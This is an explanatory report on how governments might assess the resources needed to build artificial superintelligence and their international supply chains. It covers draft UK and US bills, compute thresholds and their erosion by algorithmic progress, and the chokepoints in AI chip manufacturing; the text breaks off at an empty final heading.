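# Assessing ASI precursor resources and their international supply chains

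## What ASI precursor resources are and why governments are asked to assess them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system able to outdo humans so broadly that human authorities could lose control of it. Building one would take specialised chips and the computing power they supply, data, existing models, and people who know how to put these together. An ASI precursor is anything critical to that work, even if it has other uses. Precursors that officials can count or measure are ASI precursor resources. A government that intends to forbid ASI, or only wants to know who could attempt it, has to find out where these resources come from and who has them.

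ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, distinguished ASI from its precursors in April 2026. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour describe ASI as systems powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", and precursors as all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing such systems. They argue that a country should ban ASI even if it acts alone, because an uncontrollable system threatens the state that hosts it. They also argue that a country that gave up precursors alone would weaken itself, because armies, biologists and programmers already depend on them. For this reason, ControlAI opposes a unilateral American ban on new data centres. Leahy and Alfour instead propose regulating and monitoring precursors under international agreements that take effect only once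 enough countries have joined.

The case for an assessment follows from that last step. Leahy and Alfour do not expect rivals to keep such an agreement out of goodwill, so they call for strict mutual verification. This requires a baseline, because unless the parties know roughly how much computing power exists and who holds it, they cannot tell a country that is complying from one that is hiding half its stock. A government with no interest in a ban might want the same figures for export controls or defence planning.

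### How the idea reached Parliament

ControlAI put its distinction into a draft law for the United Kingdom. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the group released the text on the eve of its introduction. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs who are not ministers about ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own. In his speech, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he said that superintelligent AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

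Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers among them, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that over 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Supporting that call commits them to less than supporting the bill, so the smaller number is the better measure of support for the bill.

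The government declined to back the bill, calling it the wrong approach, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures against national-security risks. Private member's bills very rarely become law without government support. The second reading, at which MPs debate the principle of a bill, was scheduled for 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted little progress beyond it. It is unclear whether that debate took place. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced a debate led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake. If "first" in that headline is accurate, the Commons had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier, as often happens with backbench bills.

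In an answer carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in December 2025 that the government must take the possibility of ASI seriously. He gave the job of building evidence on the risks to the AI Security Institute, a government research body. Burnham later went further in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, where he warns of AI that improves itself without human direction, announces a Cabinet committee on AI, and proposes a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. The compact's four guardrails would be human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of the four mentions chips, computing power or supply chains, and a duty to assess those remains a proposal in Sobel's bill.

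### What the bill would have a government assess

The proposal is worth reading closely because it turns a campaign slogan into instructions that a civil servant could follow. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's full draft, defines an ASI system by the harm it could do to the state. It is an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. (The wording that Pinsent Masons quoted in September differs from the draft by one word, so the text before Parliament may depart from it in other small ways.)

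On a plain reading, this definition could exclude a system that surpasses every living scientist but poses no threat to those four bodies, and it might include one that is good only at breaking into military networks. Other drafts use different definitions. An earlier amendment from Sobel and the same group referred to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed their own permanent ban. Under their definition, a system qualifies if it exceeds human cognitive ability or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

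The choice among these definitions does not matter much to a team that counts inputs. They all describe what a finished system could do, so none of them specifies anything to count before the system exists, and a developer aiming at any of them would start by acquiring much the same chips and people.

The draft splits precursors into three classes and treats each differently:

| Class of precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
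|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute (computing power), plus anything ministers add | Monitor the companies that provide them |
| Skills | Abilities of an AI system in cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology | Require developers to take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development, plus anything ministers add | Prohibit them |

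Summaries of the draft bill tend to blur the difference between monitoring resources and restricting them. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes inputs as both monitored and restricted, and the bill's statement of purpose does mention restricting precursors in general. But the bill's section on resources contains only monitoring duties. The Home Secretary could restrict resources only through the enforcement powers, by ordering a particular person to stop using particular resources, for instance on a reasonable belief that the person was breaking the law and that continuing risked contributing to ASI.

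To count as a precursor resource, an input must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput. It must also be essential to a process that materially contributes to developing an ASI system, and the Home Secretary must have named it in regulations. This last requirement makes the legal category much narrower than the one in the April essay. The Home Secretary would have to list compute but could choose whether to list other inputs, such as data, models and skilled people.

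Two sections then create work for an assessment team. Section 12 applies to anyone who "produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available" a listed resource in the United Kingdom. The Home Secretary would choose which of these providers to regulate, giving priority to those that supply a significant national share, and would publish a register of them and review it at least once a year. Each registered provider would record its customers, how much of the resource each one gets and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. It would also send the government regular returns on its total capacity, the portion going to each large customer, and any material change in who gets what. A provider that failed in these duties without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty, and deliberate concealment could lead to two years in prison.

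Section 35 would require a yearly report to Parliament on international risks, including the "global availability, production, aggregation, transfer and use" of precursor resources and the "international supply chains and service providers" relevant to them. It would also cover cross-border evasion and the risks from states and other groups. A restricted annex could hold material too sensitive to publish, and the government could share findings with other governments where that would materially reduce the risk.

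The register, backed by penalties, would give officials good figures on the British market, but the yearly report needs figures on the whole world. The draft gives officials no power to demand them from, say, a chip factory in Taiwan that sells nothing in Britain. For most of the supply chain, the team would have to rely on company accounts, trade statistics, outside estimates and whatever friendly governments chose to share.

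The phrase "service providers" also matters because the draft defines compute as a capacity to perform operations on AI hardware, which covers what the hardware can do as well as who owns it. A company that makes no chips but rents out a hundred thousand of them therefore controls an enormous amount of compute. Britain has no factory that makes leading AI chips, so such companies would probably make up much of the British register.

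### Compute and how to measure it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The developer gives the model examples or tasks, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Running the model, called inference, means using the trained parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes far less arithmetic than training, but serving millions of users can take as much or more.

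Training and running AI systems both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A training run's size is given in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and writers sometimes confuse the two. An AI chip is a processor designed to do many of these operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Compute means both the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it.

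One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them with fast cables to share the work. The building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling, is a data centre. Some developers own their data centres, but many rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its chips over a network, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. The customer and the hardware may be in different countries.

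Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, a round figure of the right order for data-centre chips. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume that it achieves 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. The chip's total over the period is

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and 100,000 such chips working together perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶.

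The House version of the American Sanders–Casar bill generally treats a system as "advanced" once its training has used 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and an official would adjust the figure every year. The 100,000 chips would perform about 31 times that many operations in the ninety days, reaching the threshold in just under three days. About 3,200 chips would take ninety days to reach it, and 1,000 chips would take roughly nine and a half months.

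A chip count can be used to estimate how much computing someone could do in a given time, but not how much they did. A modest cluster that runs for most of a year can match a huge one that runs for a day or so. A customer could also rent the larger cluster for a long weekend and cross the threshold without appearing in any record of who owns chips. The estimate also depends on its assumptions. If the chips achieve 30% of their full speed instead of 40%, the total for the large cluster falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶. The rated speed depends on numerical precision, because chips run faster when they use fewer digits for each number, so two analysts can differ by a factor of two or more without either making a mistake.

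### Four questions for each input

Compute is the easiest input to put into numbers, but an assessment has to establish the same things about every input it covers.

1. Who makes it? For a chip the answer is a sequence of companies, often in several countries, since the company whose name is on the product may have designed it and manufactured none of it.
2. Who holds it? The owner, the operator of the data centre and the customer using the chips can be three separate companies under three separate governments.
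3. How does it move? Chips cross borders in crates, past customs officers. Rented compute, model files and much technical knowledge cross over a network and leave no customs record.
4. Who could replace the supplier? Suppose one company sells 90% of some component but rivals could match its output within a year. A government that cut off its sales would cause a delay. If another company sells half of a component that nobody else can learn to make in under a decade, that company is the more serious chokepoint, a stage where control over very few suppliers is enough to stop the flow.

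Section 35 of the ControlAI draft lists production, availability, aggregation, transfer and use, which cover the first three questions. It doesn't cover the fourth, which is the hardest to answer from records because it concerns factories that don't exist yet and how quickly someone could build them.

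## Deciding which inputs to count

Almost everything in a modern economy contributes something to AI, even the concrete in a data centre's floor, so an assessment team needs a test for what to include. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides part of that test by naming four properties that make compute easier to govern than other inputs: officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and its supply chain has few suppliers. These properties help show whether a government could control an input. Whether control is worthwhile also depends on how much AI developers need the input and how much other users need it.

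The test for whether to count an input has six parts. An input is critical if a developer who lacked it would fail rather than just take a little longer. It is scarce if demand exceeds what is on sale, and hard to replace if no other supplier or method could fill the gap soon. It is observable if an outsider can find out who has it without taking the holder's word. A government can deny access if it can stop someone from getting the input or take it away afterwards. Ordinary use is everything the input does for people with no interest in ASI.

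An input belongs in the count if it is critical and observable. The answers on denial and ordinary use matter later, if ministers want to restrict the input and need to know what that would cost. The results below, for eight inputs, rest more on judgement than on measurement.

| Input | Critical | Scarce | Hard to replace | Observable | Access deniable | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
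| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; small lots are easy to hide | Yes before sale, harder after | Very large |
| Chipmaking equipment | Yes, one step back | Yes | Yes, for many years | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Rented compute | Yes, for developers with few chips of their own | Yes | Partly; other providers exist | Through providers' records | Yes, and quickly | Very large |
| Electricity | Yes | In some places | No | Yes, at large sites | Yes, at large sites | Universal |
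| Data | Yes | Only specialised data | Varies | Poorly | Rarely | Universal |
| Model weights | Useful as a starting point | Only unreleased ones | Varies | Poorly | Only before release | Large |
| Algorithms | Yes | Only secret ones | Varies | Poorly | Only while secret | Large |
| Skilled people | Yes | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, for some years | Partly | Partly | Large |

Electricity is critical, but it comes from so many sources that a national total is a poor guide to who could build ASI. Power use is still worth recording at large sites, because a building that draws a hundred megawatts is hard to hide and its power draw gives a rough check on the number of chips its owner declares.

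Data, algorithms and model weights (the trained parameters, stored as files) are hard to count because anyone with a copy can make another without removing the original. Algorithms also have no unit to count. A team can record who has the best private data or which developers have released their weights, but a total would mean very little. People are easier to count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, which would make it hard for a state to recruit many of them in secret.

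### Chemical and nuclear precedents

Governments have drawn up precursor lists before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, overseen by the OPCW, bans weapons whose ingredients also have industrial uses. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts those chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons, closely related chemicals and the precursors for the last step in making them. One criterion for Schedule 1 is that a chemical has little or no legitimate use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals and important precursors that industry may make in bulk.

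The schedules group chemicals by both their danger and their ordinary uses, so the rules can differ between schedules. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare it in advance. According to the annex, the schedules only identify what inspectors should verify and do not define chemical weapons. ControlAI separates ASI from its precursors in much the same way.

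AI chips would fit Schedule 3, since they matter a great deal and industry buys them in bulk. No input clearly fits Schedule 1. Systems that automate AI research may come closest, but they can also write ordinary software.

The comparison also fails in other ways. Chemists know how to make nerve agents, so they can say which precursor enters at the final stage, but nobody has built an ASI, so its final stage is unknown. A reaction uses up its precursors, which lets an inspector compare the tonnes that entered a plant with the tonnes that left. Chips are not used up, and the same chip can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. Thirty tonnes of a precursor will make about as much nerve agent next year as this year, whereas a given amount of compute produces a better model each year.

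*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, by knowing where the chips are and stopping smugglers. It says that both require elaborate manufacturing, and that the amount of compute largely determines an AI system's abilities, as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. To support the claim about compute, it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and the model's scores on standard tests.

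That correlation probably overstates the effect of compute. Newer models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the improvement came from the algorithms. Civilian use is a bigger difference between chips and highly enriched uranium. Few civilians need the uranium, so a government can refuse it to nearly everyone with little economic harm. Advanced chips run office software, medical research and online services, so the same policy would be enormously expensive. But Hendrycks and his co-authors have a narrower policy in mind, aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers.

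They also do not apply the uranium comparison to model weights, which they propose to protect as secrets. An inspector can detect a uranium theft because material is missing from the store, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Why compute usually comes first

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil because both are useful to armies and economies, scarce, concentrated in few hands, and open to control. Citing press reports, the essay puts OpenAI's spending on compute at nearly ten times its spending on salaries. It adds that one of Nvidia's flagship chips costs three times as much as its equivalent did five years earlier, after inflation. It cites US limits on exports of chips and chipmaking tools as evidence that governments can control compute, though it acknowledges that this control is imperfect.

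Those are reasons to start with compute, and the first two also suggest that developers see no cheap substitute for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs behind frontier AI progress. It reports that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

The usual objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed. IAPS itself gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in late 2024 matched GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. The essay argues that developers use such savings to train larger models, and that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips instead of buying more.

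This is a good argument that compute still matters, but it doesn't solve the problem with a law that sets a fixed FLOP limit. A developer who only wants to match the best model of three years ago can use the savings to stay under the limit.

### How fast a threshold wears out

The yearly efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls in a year. At a gain of 3, a result that took 9 units of compute takes 3 units a year later and 1 unit the year after. Researchers have published very different values for this factor, partly because they measure different things.

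The most familiar value, about 3, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and fitted equations that separate the effect of larger models from that of better methods. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. The study covers only pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, so it leaves out much of what developers have improved since. The estimate was still in use in October 2026, as one of four that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools. Another of the four, for image recognition, gives a halving time of nine months.

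Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached about 6 with newer data. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit from adding compute, and b the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, so that the methods stayed constant. Their central values were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which give e^1.77, or about 5.9.

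The weak point is k, because only three model families were usable, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 gave a gain of about a factor of 4 a year and LLaMA 3.1 about 20, and the full range was from 1 (no gain) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of several test scores, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Individual lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, though some of them rest on only two or three models. The author's own forecast is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

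Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* disputed the method. One claimed that two unusually wasteful models had produced the high result, but withdrew the claim after the author removed both and got results of 44 and 16. Other objections held up better. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models shift part of their computing from training to use, which this method does not measure. The critic who withdrew the claim still thought 3 was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the compute needed for one recent score would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

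Much of the gap between the estimates of 3 and 60 arises because some measure developers who are catching up and others measure those who go first. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the yearly gain then leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The first developer of ASI will have no such system to distil, so a government should lean towards the lower estimates for the first ASI and towards the higher ones for the spread of a capability that someone already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews this literature, gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also suggests that much of the gain comes from better data.

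If the yearly gain is g, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to 10²⁶/g³ FLOP after three years. The last column below uses the example chip from the previous section, which performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in ninety days.

| Yearly gain | Compute for the same result after three years | Example chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 for 90 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,200 for 90 days |
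| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 150 for 90 days |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | About 8 for 90 days |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 for about 13 days |

If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the developer still needs a small data centre, whereas at 6 times the equipment fits in a few rooms. A law that officials update once a year, as they would under the Sanders–Casar bill, would be out by a factor of 3 to 6 just before each update. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem for anyone who measures inputs in money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this means the cost of a given result falls about 3.9-fold a year, or nearly 60-fold in three years.

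The last two rows of the table are the most doubtful because they extend a short burst of catch-up across three years and assume that small training runs benefit as much from better algorithms as large ones. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that small runs benefit much less. At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware brought over a similar period. At the training budgets of 2023, the paper estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold, most of it from the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This difference would reassure a government worried about small hidden clusters, but it is based on a long extrapolation, because the experiments were tens of thousands of times smaller than the training runs they are meant to explain.

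Barnett accepts that a threshold would have to fall over time, and expects compute-based rules to fail if a single consumer chip ever becomes enough to train a dangerous model. The regime in *The Closing Window* therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments will probably need some such restriction if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months. Algorithms are among the hardest inputs for an assessment team to count, yet they affect how capable a model a given number of chips can train. The team can at least publish its efficiency assumption as a range beside every compute figure.

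### Whether to act on one input alone

A government that counts compute first need not restrict it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed restricting it in the United States. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres, including work in progress. It would cover any site that runs AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Officials could therefore identify many of these sites without knowing what they compute.

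The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or overriding local objections. Meanwhile, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site. These would help an assessor because they include energy use, but the number of chips is not among the eleven required items.

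In the bill's findings, the sponsors quote warnings from AI executives and scientists about mass unemployment and loss of control. The bill's conditions respond to complaints about power bills, pollution and subsidies. Data centres are a practical place to intervene because there are few of them and they are large and fixed in place.

Leahy and Alfour reply that a moratorium would not stop ASI, because companies would spend on better algorithms instead and run them in data centres they already have, or build abroad, for instance in the United Arab Emirates or China. Foreign developers would continue regardless.

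Their evidence on algorithms comes from a single model. Training GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 at the time, and training an equivalent now costs about $73. That 590-fold drop over seven years averages roughly 2.5-fold a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of it, so the example is at the slow end of the estimates above.

A rough calculation suggests that a complete freeze on physical compute would remove about half to three-fifths of the yearly growth in "effective compute", counted in doublings. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates this growth by multiplying growth in physical compute by the efficiency gain, and conservatively puts it at about tenfold a year. Using the safety report's fivefold growth in training compute and an efficiency gain of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If physical compute stopped growing, the rate would fall to 3-fold.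 With an efficiency gain of 6, it would fall from 30-fold to 6-fold. Leahy and Alfour give little credit to this substantial slowdown, though it falls well short of the stop they set as their standard.

The slowdown would begin late. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most AI compute in use went to inference, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could enlarge its training runs for some time by serving fewer customers. The bill bans upgrades but does not define "upgrading." If courts read the word to include replacing old chips with new ones, the ban would limit the gains at existing sites.

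Section 4 of the bill weakens the objection that AI companies could relocate. It would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress. Read literally, that would exclude almost every country at first, and Leahy and Alfour do not discuss it. An American company could not simply ship its new chips to the Gulf, though it might still rent chips already there, because the ban covers hardware and does not mention computing services. The bill also would not bind a Chinese developer that buys Chinese chips, so the objection about foreign rivals still holds.

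The argument from algorithms also applies to ControlAI's own plan. Its draft bill would create a register, but every compute figure in it would understate what the holder could do a year later, because algorithms improve. The bill would also ban automated AI research, which could become the fastest source of better algorithms, but human researchers could still improve them.

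## Tracing how an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its Rubin processor in the United States and sells it in server racks called Vera Rubin. A Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) manufactures the processor with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that such processors need, and contract manufacturers assemble the parts into servers. Following Rubin through these stages shows which suppliers could stop its production and how long it would take to replace them.

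### From quartz to a server rack

Silicon for chips has to be extremely pure, and producing it takes quartz that few deposits can provide. The Spruce Pine mine in North Carolina supplies about 70% of the world's high-purity quartz, according to *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia. Hurricane Helene damaged operations there in September 2024, but the two companies that process the quartz were fully operating again in October. Other firms melt the purified silicon, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into discs called wafers.

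A chip factory also needs photoresist, a coating that changes chemically where light hits it. Japanese companies held 73% of that market in 2022. The same passage of the paper gives two Japanese chemical companies, JSR and Shin-Etsu, 90% of the market for lithography machines. Neither company makes those machines, so the figure probably refers to photoresist for the most advanced machines. Some lithography lasers need neon, most of which once came from factories in Mariupol, Ukraine.

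Several of these materials are by-products. Air-separation plants collect neon while making oxygen, often for steelworks, and refineries recover gallium while processing bauxite for aluminium. If chipmakers offer twice the price for gallium, some refineries may start recovering gallium that they now discard, but none will process more bauxite just to get gallium.

Chips are designed separately from all this. According to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), thousands of engineers may spend years on the circuits of one chip. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of GPUs used for AI at over 80%. That figure excludes chips such as Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller. Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. Nvidia itself depends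 on electronic design automation, the software that lays out and tests circuits before they are manufactured. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together hold more than 60% of that market and 70% of the market for ready-made circuit blocks.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC coats a wafer with photoresist, projects a circuit pattern onto it (lithography), washes away part of the coating, and then etches or deposits material where the silicon is bare. It repeats this cycle for dozens of layers over roughly three months. The machines for the steps other than lithography come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

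Meanwhile, memory makers produce HBM in their own factories. Advanced packaging joins the HBM and the processor into one unit. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, mount the units on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia, Broadcom and others supply the switches and links that let thousands of units work on one task.

The entry times in the table are rough judgements. They assume a well-funded newcomer that has no experience with the stage but can buy everything else it needs. Export controls may prevent some of those purchases.

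| Stage | Leading firms and places | Latest share of the leader | Time for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and chemicals | Quartz from the US, photoresist from Japan, gallium from China | About 70% of high-purity quartz; 73% of photoresist (2022); 99% of raw gallium (2025) | 3 to 10 years, depending on the material |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% of GPUs for AI (2025) | 3 to 5 years, longer to match CUDA |
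| Design software | Cadence and Synopsys (US), Arm (UK) | Over 60% for the three together | 5 to 10 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10 to 20 years |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Varies by type of machine | 5 to 10 years |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips (2024) | About 10 years |
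| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50% (second quarter of 2026) | 5 to 10 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | No firm public figure | 3 to 5 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | Split among several firms | 1 to 2 years |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom (US) | Varies by product | 3 to 5 years |

### Why some stages are so hard to copy

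The width of the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor that engineers have reduced to around 0.3. The best machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, an EUV machine can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

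A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures. Each exposure must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, so the work takes longer and ruins more chips.

EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Air and glass both absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. ASML produces it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The company shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. Nikon and Canon already made lithography machines, yet neither has brought a working EUV machine to market. ASML also owns part of its supply chain, having bought the firm that made its light sources and 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts, according to the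 OECD. A rival would have to develop equivalent suppliers as well as design the machine.

TSMC's advantage is harder to see, because Samsung and Intel can buy the same ASML machines. Much of the difference is in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of phone chips of one square centimetre will work, but only 45% of AI chips of eight. Manufacturers improve on this by switching off faulty parts of a large chip and selling the rest. Still, a foundry that makes small chips profitably may fail with large ones, and it can reduce D only by running wafers, finding the causes of defects and adjusting hundreds of steps.

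TSMC gets the most practice at this because its customers place large orders. Its managers said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Leading-edge factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, and the OECD concludes that only very large firms can earn an adequate return on them. Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion. If catching up is hard even for a company with Intel's experience, a newcomer may need more than ten years.

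HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer must stack a dozen or more thin memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of the stacks will work. At 95%, only about 54% will. Packaging then places the stacks beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring. A stack that fails during packaging can ruin the processor and all the good memory around it.

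Memory makers also need closer ties to their customers. In Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, describes the company's products as partly or completely customised. He cites HBM4, the newest generation, because the bottom layer of each stack now contains logic circuits. A maker of ordinary memory therefore cannot enter the HBM market just by learning to stack its chips.

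Among companies that already make HBM, however, shares can change quickly. According to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), SK Hynix's share of revenue fell from 58% to 50% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose 12 percentage points to 33%. Micron had 18%. SK Hynix probably could not force concessions from buyers by withholding HBM for long unless Samsung and Micron did the same.

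Even an experienced company needs years to add capacity. SK Hynix broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026. *記憶體缺貨到2030年！SK海力士擴產不怕變過剩 揭「這次不一樣」*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that the plant's clean room should open in the second half of 2028 and mass production should begin in the third quarter of 2029. The plant will package memory wafers that still come from South Korea.

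### Memory as the limit in late 2026

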